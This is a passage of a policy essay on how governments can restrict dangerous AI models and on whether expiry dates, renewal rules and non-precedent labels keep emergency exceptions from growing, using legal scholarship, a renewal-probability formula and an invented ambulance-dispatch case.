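Many of the critics think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic called for this power in its June 12 statement, as part of a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that a decision to block a model should draw on a third-party assessment.

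The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction, courts can review it, and Congress can override it. These conditions would apply whichever law the government used, which would close the gap left by section 3(c). The proposal doesn't specify how long a temporary restriction could last.

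Each condition would need careful drafting:

- Disclosure could expose an unfixed flaw. Congress could require a public notice with a classified annex, as it does for waivers of the Pentagon's weapons review.
- Court review would have to be fast. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and ordinary lawsuits take much longer.
- An override would face the same obstacle as a vote to end a national emergency, because the president could veto it.

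An expiry date would avoid the last problem, because the restriction would end unless the government renewed it. Suppose Lutnick's letter had been set to lapse after 30 days unless a testing body confirmed that the flaw remained. Commerce could still have acted on the evening of June 12, but it would have needed evidence by July 12 to keep the restriction. However, a dangerous model could return to the market because officials missed a deadline or hadn't finished their tests. If Commerce could renew the restriction by itself, renewal might also become as routine as the yearly notice for an emergency.

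Existing US export rules include a holding category for items that are not yet on the main control list. A classification in that category lasts one year unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for dangerous models and place those models in this category. All developers could then read the same criteria, and BIS would have to decide within a year whether to keep the control.

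In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser criticizes the government for relying on blunt tools because it has no standard process for assessing models. He argues that officials would have less need to withdraw a whole model if they could order smaller remedies, such as disabling one function or adding a filter.

Several bills address parts of the problem. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts and urges Congress to continue that work, although Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts the AI Kill Switch Act among bills in state legislatures. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great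 American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes security testing. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can control remote access, but clarifying its power to restrict models wouldn't by itself limit how long a restriction lasts.

WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight after the November elections. A new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, but committees can hold hearings and demand the framework without either.

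## Arguments for and against time limits and non-precedent labels

Legal scholars debated whether expiry dates lead to real reviews or routine renewals long before anyone proposed one for a frontier model. They also disagree about whether a non-precedent label can stop later applicants from relying on an exception, and whether exceptions tend to grow. Most of their arguments concern legislatures and courts, so applying them to an ambulance director or an AI company takes some care.

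### The case for a second look

An expiry date shifts the burden of acting. Gersen argues that it also lets the approver decide again with better information. This matters most when the first decision was probably a guess. If it was probably right, deciding again takes effort and hands opponents a chance to undo it. He therefore favors temporary laws mainly as a response to newly recognized risks.

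The argument for time limits is stronger when people are afraid. After a vivid disaster, people tend to overestimate the chance of another, and politicians may be unable to resist the pressure to act. An expiry date postpones the long-term commitment until people have had time to calm down.

A time limit could also make applicants more honest. A company that wants an approval often knows more about its product than the approver does. If the company has to apply for renewal, the approver can penalize it then for misleading claims. Investors in start-ups pay out money in stages partly for this reason. A vendor that exaggerated the ambulance system's accuracy in March would have to face the director again in May.

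### Does anyone use the new information?

Gersen describes a tax credit meant to encourage hiring, which Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

His own case study fits poorly with the argument about honesty. After September 11, insurers asked Congress for a temporary federal program to cover part of their losses from terrorism. Their supporters argued that terrorism was unpredictable, unlike earthquakes and hurricanes, for which insurers had long records. But insurers had already spent years lobbying for similar federal help with natural disasters, which got little attention in the hearings. Evidently, the prospect of having to ask for a renewal didn't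 lead insurers to volunteer this history.

Kysar (2011) is more skeptical and argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. From 1976 on, about half the US states adopted laws that ended agencies or regulations unless they passed a periodic review. According to Gersen, these laws soon fell out of favor because the reviews were expensive and their benefits seemed small or uncertain.

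Temporary approval can also distort the evidence it is supposed to produce. Gersen points out that people may rush to use a benefit before it ends, or refuse to make costly changes for a rule that may soon disappear. In the ambulance service, the vendor might assign its best engineers to the system for 90 days and move them elsewhere after renewal. The director would then be judging the system with better support than it would get in the long run.

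### A time limit makes a doubtful approval easier to grant

The main objection to time limits is that they weaken resistance at the start, which Gersen concedes on anecdotal evidence. The legal scholar Eric Posner summarizes a related argument by the historian Mary Dudziak in *Eric A. Posner Reviews Mary Dudziak's "War Time"*. She argues that people give up liberties in wartime because they expect the war to end, but one conflict follows another and the sacrifice becomes permanent.

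Easier approval can help. If the ambulance director had been able to choose only between permanent approval and none, callers might have kept being put on hold for another four months. A time limit does harm when it leads someone to approve a system they should have refused and the approval keeps getting renewed. The amount of harm depends on how often renewals are granted.

### The arithmetic of renewal

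Let *r* be the probability that a request for renewal succeeds. The first term is certain, a second follows with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected number of terms, including the first, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, an approval lasts two terms on average, or 180 days when each term is 90 days. If *r* is 0.9, the average is ten terms, or 900 days, but half of all approvals end within seven terms and about one in ten lasts more than 22 terms, or almost five and a half years.

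The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success regardless of earlier renewals, that nobody ends the approval mid-term, and that the first refusal is final. None of these assumptions is quite realistic. Dependence on a system probably makes each renewal more likely than the last, and an expired approval can be revived, as France's camera experiment was. Both would make the real average longer.

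Suppose the service shortened the terms from 90 days to 30. If *r* stayed at 0.9, the average duration of an approval would fall from 900 days to 300. But reviewers would have only a third as much new evidence at each review, so they would have less reason to change their minds. If the chance of an approval being renewed throughout a 90-day period stayed at 0.9, *r* for each 30-day term would be 0.9^(1/3), or about 0.965. The average would then fall only to about 869 days, and the service would have to hold reviews three times as often. If renewal is automatic, *r* is 1 and the approval never ends, however short the terms are.

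Making renewal harder helps more. Reducing *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the average in half. Limiting the number of renewals helps even more. The ambulance director allowed one renewal of 30 days, so the approval could last at most 120 days even if that renewal was a formality.

The same arithmetic shows when the objection to time limits succeeds. Suppose a director would grant 10 percent of bad applications if approvals were open-ended and lasted 1,000 days on average, but 40 percent if approvals lasted 90 days. Without a time limit, each bad application leads to an average of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 days of use. With the 90-day limit, the average is 0.4 × 180 = 72 days if *r* is 0.5, but 0.4 × 900 = 360 days if *r* is 0.9. The limit increases the average once *r* is above 0.64. These figures are invented, but they show that a time limit with easy renewal can be worse than none.

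The value of *r* depends partly on what happens if the approval lapses. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of temporary laws and finds that it depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would replace the temporary one, not on the temporary policy itself. This would help explain why good evidence about a temporary measure often has so little effect. It also suggests that the ambulance director should keep the contract for temporary staff, because a service that can still answer its phones without the system can refuse a renewal.

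### What a label can cancel

The arguments for and against non-precedent labels depend on why people follow precedents. In *Precedent* (1987), Schauer says an argument from precedent treats the earlier decision itself as a reason to decide the same way again. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, calls this a content-independent reason, because it doesn't depend on whether the earlier decision was a good one. The rival vendor can say "you let the others do it" without claiming that the director was right to let them.

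Following a precedent differs from learning from an earlier case. Schauer (2007) argues in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that a binding precedent constrains even people who disagree with it, whereas people follow an analogy only if it persuades them. A non-precedent label can remove an earlier decision's binding force, but the director's original reasons still count wherever the same facts recur.

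Schauer's 1987 article discusses several justifications for following precedent, including predictability and fairness. A non-precedent label deals well with predictability, because people who read it know not to plan on getting the same answer, but it does little about fairness, because similar cases can still be treated unequally.

### Agreement in a crisis

The main benefit of a non-precedent label is that it can make agreement possible. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) describes a "slippery slope inefficiency," in which people reject a good first step because they fear what others will do next. If a label reduces that fear, they can accept the first step. Indonesia's support for the Somali piracy resolution seems to be an example.

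People who agree to a decision because it is labelled non-precedent take a risk. Volokh warns that a judge's statement that a decision should not lead to a broader one may have only a limited effect, because later judges may not be swayed if they find the distinction unfair or hard to apply. A label is therefore safest for people who will have a say in the next case. On the UN Security Council, China could veto any later piracy resolution, but Indonesia held only a temporary seat.

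The label also keeps the rule intact. According to Sherwin, Schauer uses research on decision-making to argue that judges who must settle a concrete dispute are prone to several biases when they make general rules. The ambulance director has the same problem the day after the fire, which is a bad time to decide when untested systems should be allowed in general. With a label, the director can decide the case and leave the general question for later.

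But a label can also protect weak reasoning. Schauer pointed out in a 1987 article that precedent makes people look ahead as well as back. A director who knows the decision will govern later applications has to ask whether the same answer would be acceptable for the nurse advice line and the rival vendor. The label removes the need to ask, though it also confines any mistake to one case. Confining the mistake probably matters more when a decision must be made within hours, but an agency that has months to prepare has less excuse for reasoning it wouldn't apply again.

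A non-precedent label also makes favoritism easier, because an official can help one applicant without having to help the next. Price argues in *Precedent and Judicial Power After the Founding* that courts must at least consider how they decided similar cases, even if they disagree about how binding those decisions are. A label meets this requirement if people may still cite the earlier decision, as Rule 32.1 allows, but a ban on citation doesn't.

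### How one exception leads to another

Precedent is only one way for an exception to spread. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. In one of his examples, a city is considering street cameras. Some voters want them only if the police erase the tapes quickly and don't use face recognition, while others want archiving and face recognition.

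| Voters' view | Share of voters | Share who also accept the cost of new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | – |
| Limited cameras only | 20% | 14% |
| Full surveillance, or limited cameras if that fails | 60% | 42% |

A proposal for full surveillance loses at first, with 42 percent of the vote. Limited cameras win with 56 percent, because the 42 percent who want full surveillance join the 14 percent who want only limited cameras. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and full surveillance wins with 60 percent. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the result they opposed.

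A non-precedent label would not have helped them, because nobody in this example relies on precedent. An expiry date would have helped only if the city had to remove the cameras, or at least pay a lot to keep them. The ambulance service has the same problem if it leaves the ranking software installed after May 30, because granting the next request will cost little.

Other mechanisms do change people's minds. Volokh suggests that people who lack the time or knowledge to judge a policy often treat its existence as evidence that it is sensible, particularly when the subject is complicated. They may also forget the conditions attached to it. In 1979, the Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the numbers someone dialed. One of its three main reasons was that customers knew the phone company kept such records. When people cited the ruling more than 20 years later in a debate about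 tracking internet use, they largely left that reason out. People can forget a non-precedent label in the same way and remember only that the director approved an untested system.

An exception also changes which options look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive third model, participants preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. After one approval without a full test, a second such approval may look like a compromise between returning to the rule and abandoning it.

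Finally, a disadvantage of very short terms is that people may ignore each extension because it is small. Opponents who would fight a three-year extension may not bother to fight twelve extensions of 90 days.

Volokh thinks people can remember a rule with one or two exceptions, but further exceptions may eventually convince them that there is no rule. He thinks an exception does less damage if it fits a compelling general reason, such as an emergency. Justifying the exception by the fire therefore weakens the rule less than a vague appeal to operational needs would, even without a label.

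### Do emergency powers only grow?

Some civil libertarians believe that emergency powers work like a ratchet, in that governments gain power in each emergency and never give all of it back. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, doubt this. They argue that the theory lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but keep them from falling, and that it makes implausible assumptions about how rationally people consent to the changes. They think long-term technological and demographic changes explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. They also point to a possible opposite trend, the rise of individual rights.

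In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) add that people who support more security after an attack may simply have recalculated the costs. If so, a lasting change could be a sensible response to new information. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. An emergency power's survival is therefore not enough to show that something went wrong.

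This is a good answer to the claim that powers always grow, but some mechanisms can create a partial ratchet. Under the law on national emergencies, a president can declare an emergency far more easily than Congress can end it. In Volokh's camera example, the city pays for the cameras once and can then use them more widely at little extra cost. Posner and Vermeule are also writing about the balance of constitutional power over many emergencies. Even if that balance doesn't shift permanently, a particular approval can outlast its reason by decades.

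The cases below include exceptions that ended as well as ones that grew.

| Case | End date | Who renews? | Cost of renewal | Non-precedent label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers of the shuttle's O-ring launch constraint | One flight | The manager who imposed the constraint | A comparison with earlier damage | None | Six waivers in a row before *Challenger* |
| PATRIOT Act, section 215 | Fixed dates | Congress and the president | Votes in both chambers | None | Rewritten in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
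| FISA Section 702 | Fixed dates | Congress and the president | Votes in both chambers | None | Lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance continues |
| 1979 national emergency over Iran | One year | The president | A short notice | None | In its 48th year |
| Resolution 1816 on Somali piracy | Six months, later usually a year | The Security Council, with Somalia's consent | A vote and a letter | Yes | Ended after almost 14 years |
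| IMF systemic exemption | None | Nobody | None | None | Removed after almost six years |
| *Bush v. Gore* | None | Nobody | None | Limited to "present circumstances" | Lower courts still cite it |
| *Trump v. Wilcox* interim order | End of the case | Nobody | None | Not conclusive on the merits | Lower courts had to follow it in similar cases |
| French camera experiment | March 2025, now December 2030 | Parliament | A new law | None | Lapsed, then returned with a wider scope |
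| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A limited period with no maximum | The Act sets no renewal procedure | Not specified | None | Little reason to use it before December 2027 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | None | The official who granted the waiver certifies it | A yearly certification | None | Few waivers, some reclassification |
| DHS Directive 139-08 | None, according to a critic | No procedure reported | None reported | None reported | Too recent to judge |
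| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | None | Nobody | None | None, but a waiver doesn't cover later versions | Little public information |
| Anthropic's February 2026 policy change | None | Nobody | None | None, since the new rule covers later cases | Anthropic has not restored its old promise |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Until further notice" | Nobody | None | None | Lifted after 18 days |

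The table lists prominent cases, not a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate an average value of *r*. But *r* must have been much higher for some cases than for others. The emergency over Iran has been renewed 47 years in a row, which would have had less than a 1 percent chance of happening at *r* = 0.9. Even allowing for its being the oldest of many emergencies, its renewals look close to automatic.

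### Raising the bar at each renewal

Ackerman (2004) argues that renewing emergency powers should require a larger majority each time, because he fears a cycle in which each terrorist attack leads to more repressive laws. He predicts that even four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 would devastate civil liberties by 2050. He considers it a tempting mistake to insist in response that no right may ever give way. Under his plan, the executive could act alone briefly, the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months by simple majority, and later extensions would need 60, then 70, then 80 percent.

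In the renewal formula, *r* would fall at each step. Suppose the first three renewal requests succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and every later one with 0.3. The expected number of terms would be about three, compared with ten if *r* stayed at 0.9. The plan also keeps the first decision easy, when speed matters most.

A small minority could, however, block the renewal of a power that is still needed, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes. The fight over Section 702 shows that this can happen even under ordinary voting rules. An ambulance director has no legislature to consult, but the service could get a similar effect by sending each renewal to a higher authority than the last, first the board and then the health ministry.

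### Breaking the rule openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposes doing without legal exceptions in extreme cases. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that officials may act outside the law when they believe an emergency requires it, provided they openly admit what they did. The public or its representatives then decide whether to ratify the action, for example by granting immunity, or to let the officials face the consequences.

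Under this approach, the rule never gains an exception that later officials could broaden. An official who risks prosecution also has a strong reason to act only when the danger is real. The ambulance director would switch on the system in breach of the rule and tell the ministry the same day, without knowing whether the response would be thanks or dismissal.

But the approach depends on officials confessing, and those with the worst reasons are the least likely to confess. A cautious director might leave callers on hold to avoid the personal risk. The public may judge the decision by its result and forgive a reckless gamble that succeeded. Ratification can also set a precedent, since the next official will notice that the last one went unpunished.

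### No exceptions, or a different rule

An organization could also refuse all exceptions. This treats applicants equally and avoids having to decide which emergencies count. In the invented case, though, it would leave people with heart attacks waiting on the phone, and staff might hide what they were doing or decide that the system didn't "rank" calls.

A strict rule can allow for emergencies. Posner and Vermeule explain that people who want courts to enforce the US Constitution strictly in emergencies can still accept different results in a crisis, because many constitutional tests already weigh the government's interest. The ambulance service could likewise write a rule that allows a partly tested system whenever average waits exceed five minutes and a dispatcher confirms every low ranking. Any applicant who met those conditions could then use such a system without asking for an exception.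 But the service would find it hard to know before the fire which conditions to include.

If nobody foresaw the circumstances, the service can amend the rule openly, which would give the nurse advice line the same rights as the dispatch room. But amendments usually have no end date, and people who write a general rule during a crisis may give too much weight to the case in front of them.

A temporary amendment, like the IMF's 2020 increase in its lending limit, reduces both problems. It works better than a labeled exception when many applicants are in the same position, because nobody has to explain why only the first one qualified. A label makes more sense when the first case is unusual, as Somalia's was, and the approver can say why.
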